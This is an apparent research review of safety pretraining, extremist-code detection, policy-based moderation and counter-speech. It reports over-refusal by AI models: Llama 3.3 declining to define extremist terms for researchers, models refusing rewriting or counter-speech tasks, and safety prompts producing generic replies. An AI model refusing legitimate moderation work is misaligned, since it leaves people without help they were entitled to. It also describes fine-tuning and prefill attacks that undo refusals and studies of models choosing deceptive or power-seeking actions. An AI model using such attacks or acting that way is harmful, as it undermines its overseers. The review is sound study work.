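Maini and colleagues compared the ingredients by measuring attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled. Every model's rate was near zero after post-training with refusals. The team then trained the models further on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to weaken refusals. The table gives the rates after that step. Each row from the third onward adds to the ingredients in the row above.

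| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus tags, with SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe pages did worst because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so had not learned how to respond to them. The five-point gap might be due to chance, although Sam and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Maini's, also found that base models trained only on safe data were the least safe.

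*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering may not prevent toxicity because toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. Filtering may also fail here, since many of the requests can be met without such knowledge. An earlier model, SmolLM-1.7B-Instruct, wrote a repetitive but recognizable poem praising the Nazi party when asked for one. Its training corpus consists largely of educational pages, synthetic textbooks, mathematics and code, so filtering out neo-Nazi forums would probably not have prevented the poem.

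The gains from refusals and moral education may have a simpler explanation, since these models had far more practice in refusing. The team could have tested this by giving the unfiltered model an equal amount of refusal practice during post-training. They did run a similar comparison for tags. A model trained on tags only in fine-tuning had an attack success rate of about 30%, nearly four times that of the model trained on them in pretraining.

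SafeLM resists deliberate attacks less well. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained it further on harmful answers, and it then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, or more than 60% with SafeBeam. They also criticize the random placement of the tags, because a tag may come before the unsafe words it is meant to mark, so the model doesn't learn to judge what it has just read.

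### Rewriting in an artificial world

Li and colleagues also tested rewriting on invented facts about drugs, which let them control everything the model learned. They counted it as safe to say that a given drug causes heart failure, since patients ask about side effects, but harmful to name a drug when asked for something that causes heart failure. Every model learned to refuse direct harmful requests. The table shows how often two attacks got around the refusals: starting the model's answer for it, and training it further on harmless examples.

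| Pretraining data | Started answer | Harmless training | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Harmful statements rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% | Not stated |
| All mention of harmful outcomes removed | Near zero | Near zero | 53.9% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

Rewriting did worse than removal, probably because the rewritten statements still linked each drug to its harm. Removal alone also left the model able to reverse the safe facts. The same may be true of extremism, since a model that knows from history books which lies the Nazis told, and to whom, could turn that history into propaganda.

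The best method in the table added a short verdict after each stretch of text, either "safe" or "unsafe", and named the type of danger if there was one. Li and colleagues then tried it on real web pages with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model caught 91% of unsafe responses when the verdicts appeared in both pretraining and post-training, compared with 80% when they appeared only in post-training. It also raised a few more false alarms, with precision falling from 98% to 95%. This is better evidence than MEDA's or INST's that labels in pretraining help detection, though it covers many kinds of unsafe content.

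The protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. If users can train it as they like and change how it runs, attack success rises from 0% to 21% after harmless training and from 7% to 80% after harmful training.

### When to introduce the material

Maini and colleagues used their rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the start of pretraining. Sam and colleagues varied the starting point and found that the best choice depended on the test and on whether the model generated text normally or with SafeBeam.

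| Test | Best start, ordinary writing | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| Prompts with optimized attack strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam relies on the model linking the marker to unsafe text, and a model that sees the marker from the start of training has longer to learn that link. For ordinary writing, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general facts first, because early safety training could otherwise teach it only shallow rules. They did not test either explanation.

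Models that started later also saw less rewritten and refusal material in total, so timing and amount changed together. The researchers reply that amount alone can't explain the results, because more of the material didn't consistently make models safer. Introducing it early didn't clearly reduce general ability. On a trivia test, the model that had the material from the start scored 12.7%, and the one trained only on safe text scored 6.0%, which suggests that rewriting preserved some facts. But in *Safety Pretraining*, adding rewritten pages lowered the trivia score slightly, from 34.6% to 33.0%.

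### Good examples of AI behavior

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared removing bad examples with adding good ones, though it studied text about AI systems rather than extremist text. This included stories and research in which AI systems deceive people or seize power.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. They used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI from one model's data. They trained two others on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. They then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and had it choose between a good and a bad action. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad one.

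| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |

Filtering out bad examples helped, but adding good ones helped much more, even when the bad ones stayed in the corpus. The difference lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added good examples. Adding the examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try this without restarting pretraining.

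After the same post-training, the model trained with added bad examples also made bad choices less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the same effect the Harvard team found with 4chan posts.

By analogy, a developer worried about extremism might gain more from adding good responses to extremist requests than from deleting extremist forums from the training data. But the synthetic documents described how an AI assistant acts, and the model was then told during the test that it was one. A neo-Nazi post doesn't describe an assistant, so adding or removing such posts may affect a model differently. The refusals in *Safety Pretraining* are more similar to the synthetic documents. The model also only had to choose between two written options in the test, which is much easier than handling a real conversation.

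### Labels can carry a classifier's bias

Tags are only as accurate as the classifier that assigns them. If the classifier mistakes African American English for abuse, tagging keeps the examples that a filter would delete, but teaches the model that they are toxic. When the developer then asks for non-toxic text, the model may avoid the dialect, much as some detoxified models did in 2021.

Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's bias could affect their method, but they did not test the method on African American English. *Beyond Safe Data* took its verdicts from a small version of Qwen3Guard, a guardrail that may over-flag sentences about women and transgender people, according to the 2026 audit.

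### What rewriting loses

Rewriting can remove the wording that a detector needs. One page that Maini and colleagues rewrote was a historical record, not propaganda. It came from an online archive and described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees. The published extract explains racism gently but leaves out the date, the city and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs.

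The team noticed that its first prompts often produced text that skipped important details, and that asking for a teacher's script kept more of them. But the prompts still required text for schoolchildren, with sentences that were safe out of context. Under those rules, the neo-Nazi hiking invitation might become a useful warning that hateful groups sometimes organize friendly outings, but the warning would probably leave out the 88.

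The model doing the rewriting may also refuse. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models asked to remove the toxicity from hate speech refused between 3% and 32% of the time. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini for such rewriting because it refused less often than GPT-4o. Some texts still led to refusals after a second, more detailed prompt, and others could not be made non-toxic without changing their meaning. If the most hateful texts are the most likely to resist rewriting, a rewritten corpus would lack the kind of text that moderators most need the trained model's help with.

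Rewriting may also make the model refuse too much. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that changing the answers in selected training examples strengthened refusal more consistently than deleting the examples, but the model then did noticeably worse on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous. A teacher's question about Nazi propaganda could easily be such a request. Maini and colleagues, however, found no extra refusals in a test of 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so the effect may depend on what the rewritten text contains.

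A developer could try to preserve the original wording by keeping the passage, excluding it from the training loss, and adding an explanation after it. The invitation would remain in the model's input as written, but the model would be trained to predict only the sentence explaining what the 88 can mean. Nobody appears to have compared this method with rewriting.

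## Detecting coded extremist language

A rewritten page can explain a hateful group's ideas but lose the words its members use. Moderators need to know those words because extremist groups develop their own vocabularies, which researchers call cryptolects. *IYKYK* (short for "if you know, you know"; De Kock, Riabi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. On a forum for incels (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, often with great hostility to women), one member advised others to "gymcel to looksmaxx", or exercise to look better. On Stormfront, a white-supremacist site, a user ended a post with KLASP, which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Neither expression attacks anyone, but a moderator who recognizes it can infer a lot about the writer.

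In-group words let members recognize one another and confuse outsiders, so a word becomes much less useful once outsiders learn it. "Incel" has spread into ordinary English. Incels also coin words by recombining a few parts. De Kock and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,500 words containing "-cel" on one forum.

Other codes give a new meaning to an ordinary word. Hemphill's *Very Fine People* cites research on social media users who wrote "Google" for Black people and "Skittle" for Muslims. No platform can block the word "Google", and if moderators learn the code, users can switch to another company's name.

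### White supremacists who rarely swear

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that fights antisemitism, published Hemphill's study in 2022. Hemphill's team compared 274,668 posts from Stormfront and 755,807 tweets from a network of "alt-right" accounts with 509,982 comments from popular Reddit threads.

The white supremacists tended to use plural nouns for groups, such as "Blacks", where Reddit users wrote "Black people". They also mentioned these groups far more often. For example, "Jews" appeared in one in 20 Stormfront posts and one in 10,000 Reddit comments. The white supremacists added "white" to words that normally have nothing to do with race, as in "white decline" or "white genocide". They swore less than Reddit users, and slurs such as the n-word appeared in only a handful of Stormfront posts.

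A profanity filter would remove many Reddit comments about video games and keep most of Stormfront, which helps explain how Stormfront pages passed C4's blocklist. Adding "white" and "Jews" to the list would not help, since it would also remove paint catalogs and histories of the Holocaust. Hemphill advises platforms to give profanity less weight and to train detectors on text from extremist sites.

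Before analyzing a text, older classifiers often reduce each word to its root to keep the vocabulary small. This turns "Blacks" into "Black" and removes the plural that distinguished the two groups of writers.

Hemphill's team trained a simple classifier that gives each word or two-word phrase a weight, and it distinguished Stormfront posts from Reddit comments with 91% accuracy. The strongest sign of Stormfront was "anti-white". But Reddit users talked mostly about games and entertainment, while Stormfront users talked about politics and race, so a classifier could do well just by separating those topics. A harder test would have used posts by historians and anti-racism campaigners, who also write about white power. The team also compared the extremists with conservative politicians, whose most distinctive words were "house", "today" and "great", but politicians choose their public words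 more carefully than most people.

Even a classifier with 91% accuracy would be too inaccurate for searching the web. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that one document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful. At that rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 200 documents for each one it correctly flagged.

The team also looked for the codes in the Stormfront posts. "Skittle" never appeared, and users openly named the groups they hated, perhaps because they had no moderator to evade. A language model trained on all of these posts could learn the forum's conspiracy theories and still miss a code that the same people use elsewhere.

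### What general models make of the codes

*IYKYK* tests directly whether general language models understand extremist vocabulary. De Kock and colleagues collected all 19.4 million public posts made on Stormfront and an incel forum up to November 2024. For each forum, they used a statistical method to pick 3,050 words whose use seemed typical of the group. An expert with doctoral training in the sociology of these groups then read ten posts containing each word and decided whether it was in-group language, mainly by asking whether seeing the word in a neutral setting would make the writer seem more likely to belong to the group.

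The experts accepted 1,401 words from the incel forum and 399 from Stormfront. In a trial with 300 words per forum, annotators agreed well (kappas of 0.81 and 0.72), but only one expert judged each full list.

The researchers gave seven general models, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the same judgment to make. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted words that really are in-group language) and recall (the share of in-group words that the model accepts):

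F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Meta's Llama 3.3 did best, scoring 80.0% on the incel words and 64.4% on the Stormfront words. These scores can't be compared directly, because the incel list contains far more correct answers. A program that accepted every word would score 63% on the incel list and 23% on the Stormfront list, so Llama beat that baseline by more on the Stormfront list. Incel words are also easier to spot when they contain familiar parts such as "-maxx". Without those words, the best incel score fell to 71.0%.

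F1 rose by about 10% when the prompt included the experts' full guidelines, with the forum's name and ideology, rather than only a definition of in-group language. Adding posts that used the word made most models label more words as in-group language, some correctly and some incorrectly. The models did about as well when they had to find the in-group words in a whole post.

Recognizing a word as code is less useful than knowing what it means. De Kock and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.3 define 300 words from each forum, and experts checked the definitions. The model defined 44.7% of the incel words correctly with no context, and 90.3% when given the forum's name and ten posts that used the word. On Stormfront, a single post helped a great deal, but accuracy reached only 73.5% with ten posts.

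The difference probably comes from the kind of code. A reader can often work out a word like "looksmaxx" from its parts and a few examples, but examples don't show what an acronym's letters stand for. Llama correctly expanded KIGY, another Klan greeting, as "Klansman I Greet You", but turned KLASP into "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". A model also has to have learned, or look up, what the 88 in the neo-Nazi hiking invitation means. But it could learn such codes without reading any neo-Nazi posts. The ADL's public list of hate symbols explains KLASP, and a filter that keeps such pages would keep that explanation.

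Example posts can mislead too. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts the researchers supplied for it were about real helicopters. Ten posts containing "88" might similarly be about birthdays and prices. Llama made a mistake that would matter more to a moderator when it interpreted "going ER", a phrase from the incel forum, as having an outburst of distress or rage. The phrase means committing a mass murder aimed at women, and "ER" is the initials of a killer who is an icon among incels.

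Llama occasionally refused to define a term because it was hate speech, mainly when the prompt didn't include the fact that the question was for research. In these cases the model's safety training interfered with moderation, and adding a sentence of explanation to the prompt usually prevented the refusal.

De Kock and colleagues suspect that models struggle with this language partly because developers remove toxic text before pretraining. The weaker detection in the 2023 filtering experiment makes that plausible, but *IYKYK* doesn't test it, since it doesn't compare a model trained with such text to one trained without it. A model may also fail because a word is rare or newer than its training data. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may know more of the words.

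### Further training on extremist posts

The researchers also tried training a model on more extremist text. They took XLM-T, a small model trained on social media posts in many languages, and trained it further to fill in hidden words in about nine million posts from each forum. They then fine-tuned it on 70% of a set of 2,650 labelled English posts, most of which were jihadist or far-right, and held back the rest.

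One task was to rate, on a five-point scale, how urgently a post needed intervention. The other was to assign it one of six levels of radicalization, from neutral to calling for action against others. The table also includes a separate test on hate speech. The scores are F1 percentages, averaged over the possible labels.

| Further training | Need for intervention | Radicalization level | Hate against immigrants | Hate against women |
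|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 56.4 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Incel forum | 68.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 79.9 |
| Stormfront | 63.8 | 59.6 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| Both forums | 66.7 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 79.4 |

Most scores for extremism rose by two to four points. Training the model on a related task at the same time, such as identifying the ideology, raised the best scores to 69.0 for intervention and 62.1 for radicalization.

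It is less clear what the model learned. Training on incel posts helped it judge jihadist and far-right text at least as much as training on Stormfront posts did, even though that text has little to do with dating. De Kock and colleagues suggest that radical communities share features of language. But the model might simply have become better at informal English, and training it on millions of ordinary forum posts would have tested that. On French posts, the extra training brought no consistent gain and usually lowered the radicalization score, which fits either explanation. The hate speech results are better evidence that the subject of the posts matters, since training on each forum helped with hate speech against the group that forum mainly attacks, though only by 1.1 points.

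The gains are also uncertain because the researchers tested on a few hundred posts at most. They averaged five training runs, which reduces random variation from training but not from the selection of test posts.

HateBERT, a detector from 2021, is a version of Google's early language model BERT, trained further on about 43 million tokens from Reddit communities banned for hateful, offensive or abusive content. According to *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021), it did better than ordinary BERT on three sets of offensive, abusive and hateful posts. Those tests concern hate and abuse in general, so they don't show whether HateBERT can recognize a politely argued ideology.

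### Labelling posts by their source

Detectors normally learn from examples that people have labelled one by one, which is hard to do for extremism because two people reading the same tweet often disagree about whether it is white supremacist. In *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language*, Yoder, Diab and colleagues (2023) avoided most of that work by labelling posts according to where they came from, a form of weak supervision.

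The researchers gathered 4.3 million posts and other texts from sources such as Stormfront, leaked neo-Nazi chats, 4chan users who had chosen Nazi or similar flags, and manifestos. Since people on these sites also discuss computers and the weather, they used an algorithm to sort the text into 30 topics and kept the six most ideological. They ended up with 118,842 texts labelled as white supremacist.

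For contrast, they collected 159,019 neutral texts on similar topics, including Reddit discussions of politics and Europe. A classifier trained on these can't succeed just by separating politics from video games, as Hemphill's might have done. They also added 87,807 anti-racist texts so that the training data would include friendly mentions of minorities.

The researchers then compared a small language model trained on these labels with one trained on posts labelled by hand. When they trained on hand-labelled posts, they left out the set used for testing. The scores are AUCs, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

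| Training labels | Tweets, first set | 4chan, 8chan and a pro-Trump forum | Tweets, second set | Offline propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 55.2 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 68.5 |
| By source | 71.0 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 85.1 |
| Both | 70.0 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 89.2 |

Labelling by source worked better than labelling by hand on every test, and the classifier also performed well on other collections. Some of the tests were easier than they look, because its training data already included posts from Twitter and 4chan. Only the offline propaganda, which the ADL had recorded, came from a wholly new setting. On that test, an older classifier trained on just 1,999 hand-labelled tweets scored 89.1, almost the same as the best new one. Its labels counted hate speech against minorities as white supremacist, while the other two hand-labelled sets used narrower definitions. That may be why a classifier trained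 on all three sets combined scored only 68.5, and it suggests that the definition of extremism used for labelling can matter more than the number of examples.

The low scores on the first set of tweets may be due more to unreliable labels than to the classifiers. Agreement between the human annotators was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.11.

Adding the anti-racist texts made the classifier fairer but slightly less accurate overall. Its accuracy on HateCheck sentences that mention minorities harmlessly rose from 60.5% to 69.2%, while its average AUC on the four tests fell from 84.3 to 82.8. It still classified almost a third of those harmless sentences as white supremacist, including some that quote hate speech to condemn it.

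Yoder and colleagues warn that their data is all in English and mostly from 2015 to 2019, so the classifier may miss newer language. They also dropped posts of ten words or fewer, which are hard to interpret without context. A typical post on the incel forum studied in *IYKYK* has 44 characters, or about eight words, so a similar detector for incel language would have to exclude most of the forum's posts or find another way to supply the context.

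### Giving a general model a written policy

A platform can give a general model a written policy and ask whether a post breaks it, instead of training a detector, and can edit the prompt when the rules change. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes two such prompts for hate speech, neither of which mentions coded language. One tells the model to remove only posts that explicitly dehumanize people for a characteristic such as race or religion, and to allow slurs used without that intent. The other tells it to remove anything that could be considered disrespectful, and to remove the post when in doubt. The first policy might allow a polite essay on expelling a religious minority, while the second would remove a friendly greeting that contains a reclaimed slur.

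Nikolaev and Mattheis found that the choice of definition changed what models flagged as extremist. In their sample from Dolma, Google's Gemma 4 flagged 195 documents under the British government's definition, which concerns ideologies that aim to destroy other people's rights or democracy. It flagged 301 under a definition by the extremism researcher J. M. Berger, which concerns groups that believe they can survive only through hostile action against outsiders. Mattheis read ten documents for each definition. Of the ten for the British definition, five were extremist and none were merely hateful, while of the ten for Berger's, two were extremist and four were merely hateful. Ten documents are too few to rank the definitions, but the difference is consistent with what each one covers.

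A model may also fail to apply the definition it is given. Llama 3.3, the best model in *IYKYK*, flagged 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone but only 1,262 when asked whether a document met any of three definitions, including Berger's. If it had applied the definitions consistently, it would have flagged at least 1,356 the second time.

Some developers now train models specifically to follow policies. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe one with nine billion parameters in *CoPE*. They wrote strict, moderate and lenient policies on the same subjects and labelled the same posts under each. A post could violate the policy in one training example and be acceptable in the next, so the model had to read the policy to succeed. The two lead authors work for Zentropi, the company that developed the model. This table gives F1 scores for hate speech on their own test set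 and on Ethos, a set of comments from outside the company.

| Model | Own test set | Ethos |
|---|---|---|
| CoPE | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 84% |
| ShieldGemma, a guardrail | 80% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 3, a guardrail | 74% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a general model | 73% | 74% |

On Ethos, the two guardrails with fixed rules do almost as well as CoPE. CoPE's larger lead on its own test may come from having learned how its developers write policies and label posts. Still, it matched GPT-4o on Ethos and is small enough to run on one graphics card.

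However, coded language is a poor fit for CoPE's training. Chakrabarti and colleagues wanted the right answer to be unambiguous, so they avoided policies that require outside information or a judgment about the author's intentions. Deciding whether the hiking club's 88 is a birth year requires both.

OpenAI released two policy-following models in October 2025. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model is given several policies at once and must judge a text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. But OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than its policy-following models.

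OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends models that reason from a written policy when a platform has too few examples to train a good classifier, or when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier and speed matters less. New extremist codes often meet both conditions. A group may have used a word for only a few weeks before a moderator sees it.

### A test on ordinary posts

The best recent evidence about policies comes from research on general moderation. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested general models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They labelled the posts themselves using Bluesky's categories, which include threats, intolerance, pornography and rudeness, but have no separate category for extremism.

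On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy, compared with 0.22 for the moderation system Bluesky uses. Only 27 of the posts broke the rules. Gemini found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 others, while Bluesky's system found about three and wrongly flagged none. A platform that removes posts automatically might prefer Bluesky's more cautious system, but one that sends flagged posts to a human moderator would probably prefer Gemini.

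Detailed rules helped more than general principles. When the prompt gave only the name and a short description of each category, models flagged far too much. Adding each category's exact scope and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 by up to 25%. For Gemini, past decisions on similar posts worked as well as written rules (0.59) but cost about three times as much to run.

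Llama Guard, a model specialized for safety, scored 0.14, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Llama Guard still scored lower when given Bluesky's full policy. Meta built it to check conversations with chatbots against a fixed list of dangers, so the result isn't evidence against detectors trained on extremist forums. But a platform can't assume that a model specialized for one kind of harmful text will detect another kind well.

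### Who finds the next code?

*Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarizes a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 hate-detection studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 30.4% of the studies fully addressed implicit hate, which includes coded language, sarcasm and stereotypes, and only six combined a language model with a structured source of knowledge, such as a database of cultural references. All six date from 2024 or 2025. These figures don't measure how accurate the detectors were.

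A platform could keep a glossary of codes like the 88 and add the relevant entry to the prompt whenever a post contains a listed term. For the hiking invitation, the entry would give both meanings of the number and list other signs to check, such as the club's logo or its other posts. The general model would not have to learn the code in pretraining, and unlike a detector that returns only a score, it could explain its answer to the moderator.

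Someone still has to notice a new code before it can go into the glossary. For *IYKYK*, a program searched millions of forum posts for unusual words, and experts read the examples. De Kock and colleagues conclude that developers may need separate models for generating text and for monitoring extremism, and they share the posts and their adapted models only with verified researchers. A company could similarly filter extremist posts out of its chatbot's training data and keep them for a detector that the public never uses. The chatbot would then depend on that detector, or on an up-to-date glossary, when someone asks it to write a recruitment post in a code it has never learned.

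## Writing counter-speech

Once a moderator has found a hateful post, someone can reply to it instead of removing it. A good reply depends on the post's claims, its target and the reply's likely readers, whereas detection only requires classifying the post as hateful or not.

*Is Safer Better?* (Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues, 2024) divided posts from Stormfront into premises, a conclusion and an "implied statement", which is the stereotype behind the post. The writer may never state it.

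Suppose someone writes in a local jobs group, "My cousin hired two Marshfolk and both were late all week. Don't make the same mistake." (The Marshfolk are the invented people from an earlier example.) The premise is that two employees were late, and the conclusion is that nobody should hire Marshfolk. The implied statement is that Marshfolk are unreliable.

A generic rebuke might be, "This is a harmful stereotype. We should all treat each other with respect." It could be posted under almost any hateful post, and an employer who half believes the claim would learn nothing from it. A reply that addresses the claim itself might be, "That's annoying for your cousin, but it's two people. Did anyone ask them why? The first bus from the marsh gets in at ten past eight."

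The second reply accepts the premise, rejects the generalization and offers another explanation. It is aimed at employers in the group as much as at the writer, who may never change their mind. It also depends on a fact about buses, and if a model made that fact up, the writer could easily dismiss the whole reply.

### Why models write generic replies

Bonaldi and colleagues tested whether a model argues better when told which part of a post to answer. They had Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, reply to 227 Stormfront posts, and 17 volunteers rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5. Replies aimed at a post's implied statement had the best overall score. They scored 3.38 for cogency (how many sound arguments they made), compared with 3.18 for replies to the post as a whole, but that gap could be due to chance.

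Adding a safety prompt to answer with care and avoid "negative content" had a clearer effect, lowering cogency from 3.38 to 3.04. The replies were no more suitable in tone, and they more often denounced the post without answering it. These results come from one small, old model, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

Facts alone didn't make a reply cogent. Bonaldi and colleagues give the example of a reply to a post praising slavery. The reply correctly lists the laws that abolished slavery but gives no reason why slavery was wrong.

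The researchers also made the task easier by giving the model a tidied version of each argument and, in one condition, the implied statement. Their annotators had found some of the original posts hard to follow because of their special vocabulary and unexplained conspiracy theories. The scores therefore measure how well a model argues after someone has explained the post to it.

Larger models have the same weakness. In *Debunking with Dialogue?*, Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević used detailed prompts based on psychological research to have GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral answer conspiracy theories. The replies were often generic, repetitive or superficial.

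### Learning from pairs of posts and replies

Developers can also train a model on examples of good replies. *CONAN* (2019) introduced the first large multilingual dataset of hateful statements paired with expert answers, and several other datasets followed. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) reports that more than 100 staff of nongovernmental organizations contributed to CONAN, using facts, humor and warnings to answer hatred of Muslims.

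| Dataset | Contents | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| CONAN | 4,078 original pairs in English, French and Italian, expanded to 15,024 | Expert replies, labelled by type |
| Multitarget CONAN | Pairs about several groups | People and a model extended 880 expert pairs |
| DIALOCONAN | Dialogues with several turns | Replies to a person who argues back |
| ML-MTCONAN-KN | 2,384 examples in Basque, English, Italian and Spanish | Background knowledge for each reply |
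| Reddit intervention dataset | 5,020 Reddit conversations | Human replies to real users |

In fine-tuning, the model receives the hateful post and learns to produce the reply. It therefore trains on hateful text, but always paired with an answer, much as with the refusals that Maini and colleagues added to pretraining. The hateful text in these datasets can also be milder than what people post on forums. A model could learn from CONAN how to answer a common claim about Muslims without seeing a code like 88.

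Fine-tuning on such pairs doesn't always help. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which versions of Llama 2 answered 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. Most of the comments were obscene or insulting, so the test concerns toxicity more than extremism. Almost 4,800 people rated replies from seven versions. The four fine-tuned versions did worse than the original model on relevance, adequacy, truthfulness and persuasiveness. The original model did slightly better on some measures when its prompt included earlier messages from the conversation.

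Length may explain part of this result, since the fine-tuned models' replies averaged 12 to 19 tokens, while the original model's averaged 56. The raters also agreed little with one another, and they judged how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it persuaded anyone.

Cima and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed the kind of message the model wrote. After training on Multitarget CONAN alone, 82.8% of its replies contained no sign of moderation, such as an appeal to a rule or a request to stop, whereas the original model's replies always contained one. But the expert replies in that dataset rebut a claim without telling the writer how to behave, so the model had learned to do the same. The reply about the marsh bus would probably also be judged to contain no sign of moderation.

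One of the study's comparisons comes close to testing exposure to toxic text. Fine-tuning some versions on about 7,500 ordinary exchanges from political forums, 19.4% of which scored above 0.5 for toxicity, multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. However, this fine-tuning came at the very end of training and taught the models to write the way Reddit users reply to each other, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of including such text in pretraining.

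### Hateful posts with no instructions, and refusals

*Decoding Hate* (Piot and Parapar, 2024) tested how models respond to a hateful post and nothing else. A classifier labelled 68% of Llama 2's responses to posts from the CONAN dataset as hateful, compared with 5% of GPT-4's. The researchers then labelled responses to 100 of the posts by hand. Llama 2 wrote hate speech in response to 80 of them, GPT-3.5 wrote counter-speech for 96, and Gemini Pro declined to engage with 81.

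These rates are higher than they would be for typical posts, because the researchers picked posts to which at least one model had seemed to respond hatefully. Llama 2 may also have treated some posts as text to continue, as a base model would. When prompted to write counter-speech, it did so for all 100 posts in a hand-labelled sample. The classifier still marked 10% of those replies as hateful, another case of a detector misclassifying counter-speech as hate.

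The models in that study are now several generations old. Gemini's lack of response wasn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody had asked it for anything. Refusal is a bigger problem when a teacher or campaigner quotes a hateful post and asks for help answering it. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) reports that models "sometimes refuse to complete the task" when asked to reply to hateful Reddit posts. Llama 3.3 also refused some requests to define extremist terms.

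At least one newer model will write counter-speech. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) gave GPT-5 hateful posts from a Chinese dataset, told it that it was an expert in counter-speech, and obtained eight replies in each of eight styles for every post. The prompt also stated a legitimate purpose and included sample replies. A user who pastes in a post and types "what do I say to this?" gives much less context, so the result doesn't show how often current models refuse ordinary requests.

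### Do replies change what people post?

Researchers have tested counter-speech on real users, mostly by replying to racist or xenophobic posts on Twitter, now X. They found these posts largely by searching for slurs and other keywords, so the results are more about open hatred than carefully argued propaganda.

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, randomly assigned 1,350 users to receive either no reply or one of three kinds of reply, all posted by people. The first kind appealed to empathy, as in "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this". The second warned that friends and family could see the tweet, and the third used a humorous picture.

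Only empathy had a consistent effect. Users who received empathetic replies were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet, and they posted an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. After correction for testing several outcomes, the *p*-values were 0.053 and 0.112, so neither result is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

*Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 2,102 tweets, gives firmer evidence on deletion. After a reply that encouraged them to take a minority's perspective, 8.7% of users deleted their tweet, compared with 5.1% of those who got no reply. The figure was 6.6% after simple disapproval, but that increase over no reply could be due to chance. The perspective replies didn't significantly reduce later xenophobic tweets.

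Replies may also affect other readers. Tweets that received a perspective reply got an average of 0.9 likes, compared with 2.0 for tweets with no reply, though the difference was no longer significant after correction. The tweets' writers were rarely persuaded in public. Of the 418 answers they sent to the researchers' accounts, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the hateful message or attacked the account.

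In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) assigned 2,664 users on X to receive no reply, a fixed message, or a reply that Llama 3 had written for the user's post.

| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts over two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.1 | +3.4% |
| Fixed, empathy | 3.9% | 9.2 | +3.0% |
| Fixed, warning | 7.7% | 8.0 | +1.9% |
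| Llama 3, empathy | 3.7% | 8.2 | +9.7% |
| Llama 3, warning | 5.2% | 9.2 | +4.5% |

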